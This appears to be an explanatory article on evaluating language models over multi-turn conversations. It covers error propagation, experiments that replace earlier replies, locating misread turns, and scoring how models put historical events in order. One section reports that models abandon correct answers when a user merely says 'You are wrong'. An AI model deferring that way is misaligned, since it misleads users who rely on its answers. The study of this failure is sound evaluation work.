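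The user's messages are scripted. For object selection and references, the model's earlier replies are fixed too, so every model receives the same conversation. In the other four groups, each model continues from its own replies, which is more realistic but gives each model a different history.

The separate scores reveal differences that the average hides. These are the percentages of weighted requirements that four models met:

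| Model | Early constraints | Latest values | Distant references | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.2 | 84.9 | 69.0 | 77.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 48.9 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 53.8 | 76.6 | 71.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1 | 83.4 | 49.9 | 71.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same average, but Gemini is about 30 points worse at using the latest values and 27 points better at resolving distant references. GPT-5.5 had the highest average but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. Ye and colleagues chose the 209 conversations from 1,340 candidates partly because they were difficult and showed differences between models, so failures should be less common in everyday use. Each cause has only 34 or 35 conversations, so small differences between models mean little.

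The items about outdated values come closest to testing self-contradiction, but a self-contradiction test can score the same answer the opposite way. In one conversation, the monthly price of a software plan changes from 99 to 79, then to 129, and then back to 99. A model that answers 129 at the end is wrong, but it may be repeating its own earlier reply and so be consistent with itself. The correct answer, 99, contradicts that earlier reply, so a detector without a rule for revisions would flag it.

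Ye and colleagues attribute Gemini's low score on these items to its earlier replies, which keep old values in the conversation, where they interfere with newer ones. Models made fewer of these errors when the researchers gave them only the user's messages, but keeping the assistant's replies helped with constraints mentioned in passing.

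## Testing whether earlier errors cause later ones

If a model gives a wrong fact in its first reply, that reply becomes part of the input to every later one. A later reply may repeat the error or build on it, which researchers call error propagation. A rising error rate over a conversation may come from propagation, but it could also have other causes. To show that one error caused another, a tester has to change the earlier reply and see whether the later one changes too.

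### HALLUHARD's three-turn conversations

HALLUHARD, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, starts from 950 seed questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from published guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers had 5 to 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000.

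The tested model answers the seed question. A user model then reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, which the tested model answers. This happens twice, so each conversation has three turns. In law, research and medicine, each question ends with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of these three domains and all 200 on programming.

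The table gives hallucination rates in percent, averaged over the three turns.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

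Claude's average rate was higher than GPT's without search but lower with it. Search made the biggest difference in research and medicine. Claude's rate in programming and GPT's in law were slightly higher with search, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. All the models in the study came out in 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

### Why a rising error rate is weak evidence

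Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, and fell in programming. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to earlier errors carrying into later turns, because they often saw the same wrong citation in several turns of a conversation. For seven models on the research questions, they measured the share of wrong first-turn references that reappeared later. It ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning (34 of 166).

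A repeated reference does not show that the first mention caused the second. A model that invents a paper once may invent the same paper in a fresh conversation, because it draws on the same parametric knowledge. Exact repeats are also fairly rare, at 137 of 1,860 wrong references (about 7%) across the seven models. Unless later turns contain far fewer wrong references than the first, most of the later ones must be new. Earlier errors could still have caused some of these in less obvious ways.

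The questions also change from turn to turn. In the legal domain, the prompt requires the user model to write follow-ups that are specific, focused on precedents or principles, and not repetitive, so a third question may require a less familiar case than the first. Fan and colleagues similarly attribute the fall in programming hallucinations to conversations narrowing from a broad request to build something to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent things. If narrowing makes programming easier and citing harder, it could explain both trends without earlier errors causing later ones.

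The scoring may contribute to the fall in the hallucination rate for programming. A single invented function makes the whole reply count as a hallucination, so shorter replies in later turns would lower the rate even if the model were no more accurate.

A model may also run out of sources it knows well. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found that when models listed citations in response to a single prompt, the first two were wrong notably less often than the rest, and the error rate levelled off from the third onwards. The paper suggests that models use up their most reliable knowledge first. A user model that avoids repetition could have the same effect over three turns. But the third citation in a list also follows two earlier ones, so this result can't rule out propagation either.

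Comparing conversations that began well with conversations that began badly doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 conversations are about famous subjects, where the model is wrong 10% of the time, and 100 are about obscure ones, where it is wrong 50% of the time. Within each group, its errors in different turns are independent, so earlier errors don't cause later ones.

| First answer | Conversations | Later answer wrong | Rate |
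|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 | 26 | 43% |
| Correct | 140 | 34 | 24% |

Later errors are much more common after a wrong first answer, but only because most of the wrong first answers come from obscure subjects.

### Replace the earlier answer

A controlled test keeps the later question the same and changes only the earlier reply. The interfaces that developers use to call a model usually let them supply the whole conversation, including replies the model never wrote. For example, a user asks where the League of Nations had its headquarters, and the tester prepares three versions of the reply:

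- a correct one, "The League had its headquarters in Geneva";
- a wrong one, "The League had its headquarters in Vienna";
- a neutral one, such as "Acknowledged", which contains no answer.

In every version, the user then asks which major river runs through the League's headquarters city. Geneva is on the Rhône and Vienna is on the Danube. The propagation effect is the difference between two later error rates:

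propagation effect = P(later error | wrong earlier reply) − P(later error | correct earlier reply).

Suppose the tester runs 200 such items and gets these results:

| Earlier reply | Later errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 12% |
| Neutral | 36 | 18% |
| Wrong | 62 | 31% |

The propagation effect is 19 percentage points. The tester needs the neutral version to split this into 13 points of harm from the wrong reply and 6 points of help from the correct one.

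The effect in ordinary conversations also depends on how often the model makes the first error. If its own first answer is wrong on 40% of items, propagation adds about 0.4 × 19 = 7.6 points to the later error rate. This assumes that the model's own errors cause as many later errors as those written by the tester. They may cause more, because a model usually makes its own errors on subjects it handles poorly, where it is less likely to detect them later. Wrong replies that the same model produced in other runs therefore make a better test than invented ones.

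The tester should first ask the later question alone and keep only the items the model answers correctly. The tester can also add a later question that does not depend on the earlier one, such as who was the League's first secretary-general. If the wrong reply raises errors about the river but not about the secretary-general, the model is probably basing its later answer on the wrong city. If errors rise on both questions, the wrong reply may be making the model more error-prone in general.

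### What happened when researchers removed a model's replies

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind, using only the neutral replacement. They started with 627 tasks of six types, including function calls, programming, database queries and maths problems. They gave every task to five models in two forms, once complete in a single message and once in pieces over several turns. All five models scored lower when the tasks came in pieces, with drops ranging from 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B.

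The researchers then took the finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7.

This small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 22.3 points on function calls and fell by 13.3 on programming, perhaps because the final program builds on code in earlier replies. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 14.9 points. On tasks with a simple pass or fail, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. Ye and colleagues also found that removing a model's replies helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

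"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than a normal reply, so the shorter input might have helped the model. To check, Li and colleagues repeated the word to match each original reply's word count. On 264 conversations, the short and long versions raised the score by 6.9 and 6.8 points, so length in words made almost no difference.

They also took 237 conversations in which the model had scored worse than on the complete instruction, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model rewrite everything after it. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations, but they tried about six replacements in each, so some of the improvements may have been due to chance. When they reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects two more times, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

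A failed conversation sometimes succeeds when it is rerun unchanged. To control for this, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-14B rewrite the later replies in 40 conversations while leaving the earlier reply intact. Replacing the earlier reply raised the score by 8.5 points more than rerunning the conversation did. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than the rerun, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference.

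This is good evidence that a model's earlier replies affect its later results. It is weaker evidence that factual errors propagate, because Li and colleagues removed replies whether or not they were wrong. A reply could have hurt later results because it contained a false claim, committed the model to an answer too early, or distracted the model. Replacing the wrong replies with correct ones would help distinguish these explanations.

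### Locating the turn that went wrong

Replacing every reply in turn takes many runs, so ranking the replies first by how likely they are to have caused the error would save work. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) proposes a way to do this, called Loci, for conversations in which the assistant misreads the user. Loci treats each turn as a constraint that rules out some of the things the user might want. When the user rejects the assistant's proposal, Loci finds which constraints would have to be wrong for each remaining possibility to be what the user wants.

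Suppose an assistant is guessing an animal from a list of five. It has recorded that the animal is a bird, can fly and feeds in water. It guesses a duck, and the user says no. Assume that the other four animals were equally likely at the start and that each recorded answer has a 90% chance of being right. An animal that fits only two of the three recorded answers then gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and one that fits only one gets 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009.

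| Animal | Recorded answers that would be wrong | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | can fly | 0.081 | 45% |
| Robin | feeds in water | 0.081 | 45% |
| Kiwi | can fly, feeds in water | 0.009 | 5% |
| Salmon | is a bird, can fly | 0.009 | 5% |

The score of a recorded answer is the total probability of the animals it rules out. "Can fly" scores 55%, "feeds in water" 50% and "is a bird" 5%. The scores add up to more than 100% because several answers can be wrong at once.

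Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on games of twenty questions with deliberate misreadings. At the highest error rate, failed games contained 2.7 wrong updates on average. Loci ranked a wrong update first in 74.4% of these games, compared with 62.8% for a simpler method that assumes a single error. In free conversation, where Llama 3.1 8B made its own mistakes, Loci reached the right answer with 46% to 79% fewer additional exchanges than the best competing method in each domain. Part of that gain came from a better rule for repairing suspect turns. When all methods used the same repair rule, Loci still needed 35% to 50% fewer additional exchanges.

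Llama was worse than Loci at finding its own mistakes. With the same repair rule, Loci needed 41% fewer exchanges than Llama's ranking of the suspect turns did. Llama's size may partly explain this, and a larger model might be better at finding its own mistakes.

Loci requires a complete list of possible answers, which is realistic for flights or hotel bookings but rarely for open questions about history or law. It also tests for misunderstandings of the user, not false claims about the world. In factual conversations, a tester with an answer key can find the first false claim directly. The tester can then replace that claim and rerun the later turns to see whether it caused the later errors.

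### When the user objects without evidence

A user's message can also cause a later error. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and then repeated one of three messages: "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". The message came whether or not the answer was right, and added no information about the problem.

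GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash received nine follow-ups after each of nearly 3,000 maths questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku received five follow-ups, each with a new version of the question. The table gives accuracy on the first answer and the lowest accuracy after it.

| Follow-up | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% | 81.6% → 72.5% |
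| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% | 81.2% → 71.5% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% | 80.4% → 50.0% |

As a control, the researchers put 500 of the questions to Gemini repeatedly with no follow-up message. Its accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the follow-ups probably caused most of the decline.

GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini had to answer with a single letter and no working. Guessing among five options would score 20%, so GPT-4.1-nano started not far above chance and had little firm knowledge of the answers. Claude's fall from 80.4% to 50.0% is more striking because Claude could reason step by step and began with mostly correct answers. But the new versions of its questions went beyond rewording. In one, Mark's flower pots became Samantha's picture frames, so the model had to solve the problem again in a different setting. GPT-4o, tested in the same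 way on general-knowledge questions, fell only from 89.5% to 84.1% after being told "You are wrong".

These models are old, and He and colleagues published no error bars. The results show that an objection alone can make a model give up a correct answer, but they are a poor guide to how often current models do so.

### Correct and wrong as two states

A simple model describes how accuracy changes under repeated objections. Each answer is either correct or wrong. After each objection, a correct answer becomes wrong with probability a, and a wrong answer becomes correct with probability b. If the share of correct answers is p, the share after the next objection is

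(1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p).

Accuracy stops changing when the model loses correct answers as fast as it gains them, so that a × p = b × (1 − p). Solving for p gives the long-run accuracy:

b / (a + b).

Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy, with a = 10% and b = 15%. Its accuracy is 75% after one objection and about 61.5% after nine, close to the long-run figure of 60%. A second model starts at the same accuracy, with a = 2% and b = 3%. Its long-run accuracy is also 60%, but after nine objections its accuracy is still about 73%. Most users would prefer the second model, so a tester should report a and b as well as the long-run figure.

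Accuracy can also stay steady while many answers change. Once the first model reaches 60% accuracy, each further objection turns 6% of its answers from correct to wrong and another 6% from wrong to correct.

The formula also explains why objections sometimes raise accuracy. GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and gained roughly 2 points over the follow-ups. He and colleagues suggest that random switching could explain the gain, since a model that starts below guessing level will improve if it guesses again.

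The two-state model depends on several assumptions:

- a and b stay the same from turn to turn;
- only the current answer matters, not how the conversation reached it;
- the follow-up message stays the same;
- every answer is either correct or wrong, with no abstentions.

The second assumption is less plausible when the prompt is "You are wrong." On a question with five options, a model that believes the user can rule out each rejected answer, so its next choice depends on everything it has already tried. A model may also never change its answer to an easy question but switch constantly on a hard one. Averages of a and b can still predict overall accuracy reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to any single question.

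He and colleagues estimated a and b from 80% of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. For "Think again", the prediction for the tenth turn was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini. The Gemini error is more than a third of the actual 10.6-point fall in accuracy.

Long-run accuracy needs particular caution because it can describe a conversation longer than anyone would have. For Gemini, asked "Are you sure?" repeatedly, He and colleagues estimated long-run accuracy at 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy they observed in ten turns was 36.4%. At the rate of convergence these two figures imply, the user would have to ask more than 60 times before accuracy came within one percentage point of the estimate.

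### Separate lost information, repeated errors and deference

Suppose a user pastes in a register that gives 1896 as the founding year of an invented brewery. Several turns later, the user asks how old the brewery was when it closed in 1931, and the model gets it wrong. The model may have failed to use the register, repeated its own earlier mistake or relied on something incorrect the user said. To separate these causes, the tester can start with a clean conversation and add one problem at a time.

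| Version of the conversation | Error rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: the register, a correct reply, then the final question | 4% | |
| Lost information: ten turns on other subjects before the final question | 11% | 7 points |
| Repeated error: the earlier reply gives 1891 | 23% | 19 points |
| Deference: the user writes "I think it was 1886" | 16% | 12 points |

Using a different year for each problem also makes single answers easier to interpret, especially when a conversation contains more than one problem. The correct age is 35. An answer of 40 suggests that the model used the year it gave earlier, 1891, and 45 suggests that it used the user's year, 1886. Any other number suggests lost information or bad arithmetic.

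Causes of error can also reinforce each other. If the effects of the ten extra turns and the wrong reply simply added up, a conversation with both would have an error rate of about 30%. A much higher rate might mean that the model relies more on its own earlier reply once the register is far back in the conversation.

The deference test needs two controls. In one, the user replaces the objection with "Please give the founding year again", which shows how often the model changes its answer without any pressure. In the other, the user pastes in a corrected register that actually gives 1886, so the right age becomes 45. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on the deference test but fail this second control.

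## Testing whether a model can put historical events in order

A model may correctly date the founding of the League of Nations to 1920 and the Wall Street crash to 1929, and still list the crash first when asked to put them in order. The test is a single message containing a shuffled list of events, and a short program can score the reply, so most of the work goes into choosing the events.

### Build the lists

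The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect events that each have one undisputed date. "The signing of the Treaty of Versailles" works, but "the start of the Renaissance" doesn't.
2. Remove ties and anything in a description that gives away the date.
3. Run a knowledge screen and keep only the events that the model dates correctly.
4. Draw lists of several lengths, with both narrow and wide gaps between the events.
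5. Shuffle each list and ask for the earliest event first.
6. Check that the reply contains exactly the events on the list, then score their order.

Date clues in ordering questions are easy to miss. One such question in *HistoryBankQA* (Mandal, Khandelwal and Gupta, 2025), a benchmark of questions about historical events, includes a medal won at the "2021 World Para Snow Sports Championships". A model can also work out some orders by logic, since a railway station must open before it closes.

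The tester needs to control the length of the list separately from the gap between consecutive events. If every list comes from the same century, the longer lists also have narrower gaps. Five years chosen at random from 100 are about 17 years apart on average, and 20 are about 5 years apart. The tester can keep the gap at five years while changing the length, then keep the length fixed while changing the gap.

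Each list should appear in several shuffled orders, because a model that tends to keep the order it was given will do well on a list that happens to be nearly sorted. Labeling each event with a random letter also helps, because the model can then reply with letters alone and the scoring program doesn't have to match reworded descriptions to the originals.

### Arrange, choose or verify

HistoryBankQA draws on more than 10 million dated events from Wikipedia in ten languages. Its ordering questions have three formats. The model arranges the events itself, chooses the right order from several options, or decides whether a given order is correct.

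| Format | Score from guessing | GPT-4o, English | Share of the possible gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange | 17% (three events) or 4% (four) | 40.3% | 28% or 38% |
| Choose | 25% | 65.9% | 55% |
| Verify | 50% | 55.6% | 11% |

The guessing rates follow from the published examples, which offer four options and ask the model to arrange three or four events. The rate for verifying assumes that half of the orders shown are correct. The last column is

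(score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate).

Mandal and colleagues rank arranging as the hardest format and verifying as the second hardest. After allowing for guessing, verifying looks hardest, because GPT-4o barely did better than chance. Choosing is easier because the model only has to tell the offered orders apart. In one question with four events, knowing that a football club's founding came first rules out two of the four orders offered, and one more comparison decides between the other two. To arrange the same events, the model would have to get all six pairs right.

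Some small models scored worse than guessing, which would average between 26% and 31% over the three formats. Llama-3-8B scored 10% and Mistral-7B 17%. They may not have replied in the required format, or the scoring program may have parsed their replies incorrectly. Testers who see such low scores should read the replies before concluding anything about a model's ability to order events.

HistoryBankQA does not screen out events whose dates the model doesn't know. When asked for dates in English, GPT-4o got only 48.8% right, so it probably failed many ordering questions because it didn't know when the events took place. Some events, such as the recording of an Italian village's population as 966, are also nearly impossible to date from memory. The best test of ordering is the arrange format with screened events, because guessing rarely succeeds and the reply shows which events the model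 misplaced.

### Four ways to score an order

Suppose a list has n events, which form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Researchers commonly use four measures:

- The exact match rate is the share of lists that the model returns in entirely correct order.
- Kendall's tau is (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2), where C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order.
- Spearman's rho is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)). To find S, take the number of places each event is from its correct position, square it, and add up the squares.
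- Cayley distance is the smallest number of swaps that would correct the list, where a swap exchanges any two events. Dividing it by n − 1 gives the normalised distance, which runs from 0 (correct) to 1.

Suppose a model has to put five events in order. The correct order is the signing of the Treaty of Versailles (1919), the Wall Street crash (1929), the founding of NATO (1949), the first Moon landing (1969) and the fall of the Berlin Wall (1989), but the model swaps NATO and the Moon landing. Its exact match score is 0. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Two events are each one place out, so the sum of squared rank differences, S, is 2 and Spearman's rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. One swap corrects the list, so the normalised Cayley distance is 1/4 = 0.25.

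The table compares this mistake with three others, using A to E for the five events.

| Model's order | Exact match | Tau | Rho | Normalised Cayley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B D C E (two neighbours swapped) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| B C D E A (first event moved to the end) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| E B C D A (first and last swapped) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.25 |
| E D C B A (reversed) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

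Cayley distance is a poor measure of chronological accuracy. It gives the same score for swapping events from 1949 and 1969 as for swapping events from 1919 and 1989, and it can score a complete reversal better than a single misplaced event. Tau is the easiest to interpret because the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means 90% of the pairs are right.

Random orders have an average tau of 0. *Chronological Blindness* (2026), a benchmark for putting images in order, also gives a tau of 0 to any reply that its program can't read. An average near 0 could come from random ordering or from bad formatting, so the tester should report unreadable replies separately.

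### GPT-4.1 on twentieth-century events

The most detailed study of ordering from memory is *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, by Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman. They collected over 1,000 events from Wikipedia's timeline of the twentieth century and asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each one. They kept 100 of the events it dated correctly, one for each year of the century, so no two shared a year. They then drew 20 random lists of these events for each list length.

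| Events in the list | Exact match rate | Tau | Pairs in the wrong order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 of 1 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.88 | 0.6 of 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.88 | 2.7 of 45 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.87 | 12 of 190 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.81 | 116 of 1,225 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 | about 840 of 4,950 |

As the number of events rose from 5 to 20, the exact match rate fell to zero but tau hardly changed. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman interpret this as a sign that the model keeps events roughly in place but struggles to maintain one consistent timeline.

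A constant error rate would produce nearly the same pattern. If GPT-4.1 put each pair of neighbouring events in the right order 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would get 45% of five-event lists right (0.82⁴, because five events form four neighbouring pairs), about 17% of ten-event lists and 2% of twenty-event lists. The observed rates of 10% for ten events and 0% for twenty are close to this, given only 20 lists at each length. The exact match rate can therefore fall sharply as lists get longer even if the model's ability to compare two events stays the same.

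Tau fell on the longest lists, perhaps partly because the events were closer together. In a list of 100, each event is only a year from its neighbours.

### Do wider gaps help?

To test the effect of the time between events, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman collected 30 events dated between AD 43 and 2025, including the fall of the Western Roman Empire and the founding of YouTube. GPT-4.1 dated 24 of them correctly. The researchers chose lists in which most pairs were at least 50 to 200 years apart.

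GPT-4.1 perfectly ordered 55% of the five-event lists, compared with 45% of the twentieth-century ones, and 20% of the ten-event lists, compared with 10%. Each difference is two lists out of 20. It again ordered none of the 20-event lists perfectly, and tau was 0.89, compared with 0.87.

Wider gaps may well improve performance, as the researchers conclude, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. They base the conclusion partly on the average tau over all lengths, which was 0.92 for the wide-gap lists and 0.85 for the twentieth-century lists. But the wide-gap lists had at most 24 events, while the twentieth-century average includes the lists of 50 and 100, on which GPT-4.1 did worst. At equal lengths, the differences in tau were between 0.02 and 0.04.

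The longer lists also included some events that were close together in time. Nine of the original 30 events took place between 1993 and 2025, and a list of 24 had to include any of those nine that passed the screen.

### Ordering one pair at a time

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, by Wallat and colleagues, provides stronger evidence about gaps. They took major events from 1750 to 2023, left out those with a year in the description, and asked models which of two events came first. A model that guesses gets 50% of these questions right.

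| Gap between the events | GPT-4 | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | 53.5% | 52.8% | 49.9% |
| 1 year | 56.9% | 50.6% | 51.6% |
| 10 years | 70.1% | 57.8% | 51.6% |
| 30 years | 79.4% | 64.1% | 51.0% |
| 100 years | 86.6% | 70.4% | 49.8% |

GPT-4 and Command R+ improved steadily as the gap between events widened, but Llama stayed at chance even for events a century apart. The results for Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Jamba 1.5 are less reliable because each model's score is identical at gaps of 1, 10 and 100 years, which may be a mistake in the published table.

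Llama's result is hard to explain by missing knowledge alone. In a separate test on events from the same source, it gave the right year for 53% of them. If it could date both events in 28% of the pairs (0.53 × 0.53) and answered the rest at random, it would get about 64% of the ordering questions right. It should do better still on events 100 years apart, because a date that is wrong by a decade would still put them in the right order. Llama instead scored almost exactly 50% at every gap, as a model would if it always gave the same answer, such as "yes" or the first event named. Asking each question twice, with the events in opposite order, would show whether Llama did this.

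GPT-4.1 ordered all 20 pairs in its test correctly, but the two tests are hard to compare. GPT-4.1 is newer than GPT-4, and its test used only screened events. The test was also small enough that a model that orders 86% of pairs correctly would get all 20 right about one time in 20.

### Sorting presidents

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also had models sort lists of US presidents by when they took office. They excluded Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, whose terms were not consecutive, leaving 43 names. The table shows exact match rates, with GPT-4.1's tau for comparison. GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons before answering.

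| Names in the list | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, tau | GPT-5, minimal effort | GPT-5, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87% | 0.96 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 36% | 0.93 | 40% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.93 | 15% | 100% |
| 30 | 0% | 0.95 | 15% | 100% |
| 43 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4.1's tau dipped and then rose as the lists approached the full set of presidents. The full list is easier because the whole sequence appears many times in the model's training data, so the model can recite it. To order 20 random presidents, the model has to recite the sequence while leaving names out.

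When given all 43 names, GPT-4.1 had a tau of 1.00 but an exact match rate of 0%. The scores differ because the researchers calculated tau using only the names that appeared in both the list and the reply. Those names were in perfect order, but nearly every reply also contained names that weren't on the list.

GPT-4.1 omitted at least one name from 42 of the 200 lists, most often James K. Polk, Andrew Jackson or Zachary Taylor. Omissions were most common in lists of 25 and 30 names, affecting more than half of the replies. The paper reports that the model added names to 64 lists, but its breakdown by length shows only 54, including 17 of the 20 lists with 40 names and 19 of the 20 with 43.

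According to the paper, the most frequent additions were Barack Obama and Joe Biden. But both were on every list of 43, so they can't have been additions there. The error probably comes from the scoring rule, which counts a name as an addition if it appears in the reply at a position beyond the length of the original list. If the model inserts Cleveland and Trump, the last two names move past that point and are counted instead. A scorer can avoid this by comparing the names in the reply with those in the prompt before looking at their positions.

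### Filtering before sorting

In a harder version, the model received all 43 names in random order and had to pick out the presidents who met a condition, then sort them. The table shows how many of 100 replies contained exactly the right names, in any order.

| Model | First name begins with A, B or C (8 names) | Born in Ohio or Virginia (15 names) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81 | 2 |
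| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 99 | 98 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4.1 almost always failed at the filtering stage, so there were too few valid replies to tell how well it sorted the names it picked. It included Joe Biden in 90 of its 100 replies to the first question, which suggests it often applied the initials to surnames. It included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore in every reply to the second question, though Buchanan was born in Pennsylvania and Fillmore in New York.

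The knowledge screen covered the year each president took office but not where he was born, so some of the failures on birthplaces may be due to missing knowledge. Missing knowledge can't explain the failures on first names, because the names were in the prompt.

To test sorting alone, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the 15 presidents from Ohio and Virginia. Of its lists, 44% were in perfect order, 41% had the right names in the wrong order, and 15% had the wrong number of names. GPT-4.1 scored 0% on the final answer to the combined task, so a tester who looked only at that score would have concluded that it couldn't sort these presidents at all.

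### What extended reasoning changed

GPT-5 sorted 200 out of 200 lists of presidents correctly at both medium and high reasoning effort. At low effort it made a mistake in one list out of 200, and at minimal effort it did about as badly as GPT-4.1.

The paper reports conflicting results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The main text gives a perfect score at every length, but a table in the appendix shows the exact match rate falling from 90% at ten names to 55% at 43. The rate falls by exactly five points at each step, which is oddly regular for results from 20 lists at each length. In the separate test with the 15 presidents from Ohio and Virginia, Claude sorted 82 of 100 lists perfectly when it was given the names and 97 when it had to pick them out first. It did much better with extended reasoning than without, but probably not perfectly.

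Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman suggest that extended reasoning lets a model work out the order and check it before answering. Claude's intermediate text supports this. In one case, Claude listed the presidents in order with their years in office, marked those not on the list it was sorting, and then copied the rest.

That method works well for presidents because they form a memorised sequence. Claude could produce the right order by reciting the sequence and crossing out names, without comparing any dates. People don't memorise the events of the twentieth century in a fixed order, so a model has to recall each date separately and then sort them.

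The researchers ran the event lists only on GPT-4.1, so their results don't show whether extended reasoning also corrects the order of separately learned events. Extended reasoning probably helps, since a model that passed the knowledge screen could write the year beside each event and then sort the years. A simple test would give a current model the same lists with extended reasoning on and off, and add a control with the years printed.

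*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi et al., 2026) tests nine newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a related task. Its benchmark uses 644 customs rules and orders that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. In 207 of the questions, a model has to put several of these documents in chronological order with the dates removed. The models used extended reasoning and answered from memory, with the relevant documents supplied, and with documents retrieved by a search. The best average accuracy across the benchmark's eight kinds of task, of which sorting is one, was 68.5%.

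This doesn't answer the question about event lists either. Sobhani and colleagues chose models whose training data should cover the whole period, but they didn't check whether each model knew the dates. Few models are likely to have memorised when a particular customs order took effect, so a model that misorders events from memory may only be missing a date.

### Ordering events described in a passage

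When the model is given a passage about the events, the task tests reading. The passage supplies dates or other clues, and the model has to use them to put the events in order, even if it has never heard of them. Failure on this task means something different from failure on a screened list of famous events, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

*Temporal Reasoning Breaks under Mixed Time Expressions in Large Language Models* (Sun, Tong and colleagues) tested nine models on shuffled sentences from biographies. One version gave an explicit date for every event, and the other replaced some dates with phrases such as "the mid-1990s". The table shows exact match rates for GPT-4 and QwQ-32B, a model that reasons before answering.

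| Events | QwQ-32B, explicit dates | QwQ-32B, mixed | GPT-4, explicit dates | GPT-4, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79% | 59% | 57% | 44% |
| 5 | 71% | 46% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 32% | 8% | 6% | 2% |

Both models did worse with mixed dates and with longer lists. The low scores with explicit dates are more surprising, since the model only has to sort dates that are in the text. Errors in some of the answer keys may have lowered these scores.

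In *Time Tells*, Sun, Tong and colleagues gave 100 such passages to people as well as models. Three trained annotators each put only 56% of the passages with explicit dates in the expected order, while GPT-4 scored 60%. People should find it easy to sort four or five sentences by year, but one of the printed examples may explain why they didn't. Two of its sentences describe a designer's work on East German traffic lights, and both give the year as 1961. The passage therefore has no single correct order, and a reader can disagree with the key without making a mistake. Longer passages will contain more ties, which could account for part of the fall in scores.

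Rewriting dates can introduce errors too. In one example from the larger study, a program changed "1953" to "about seven years after the founding of the People's Republic of China". The People's Republic was founded in 1949, so the new phrase means about 1956. The error didn't change the order of events in that passage, but a three-year shift could reverse two events in another.

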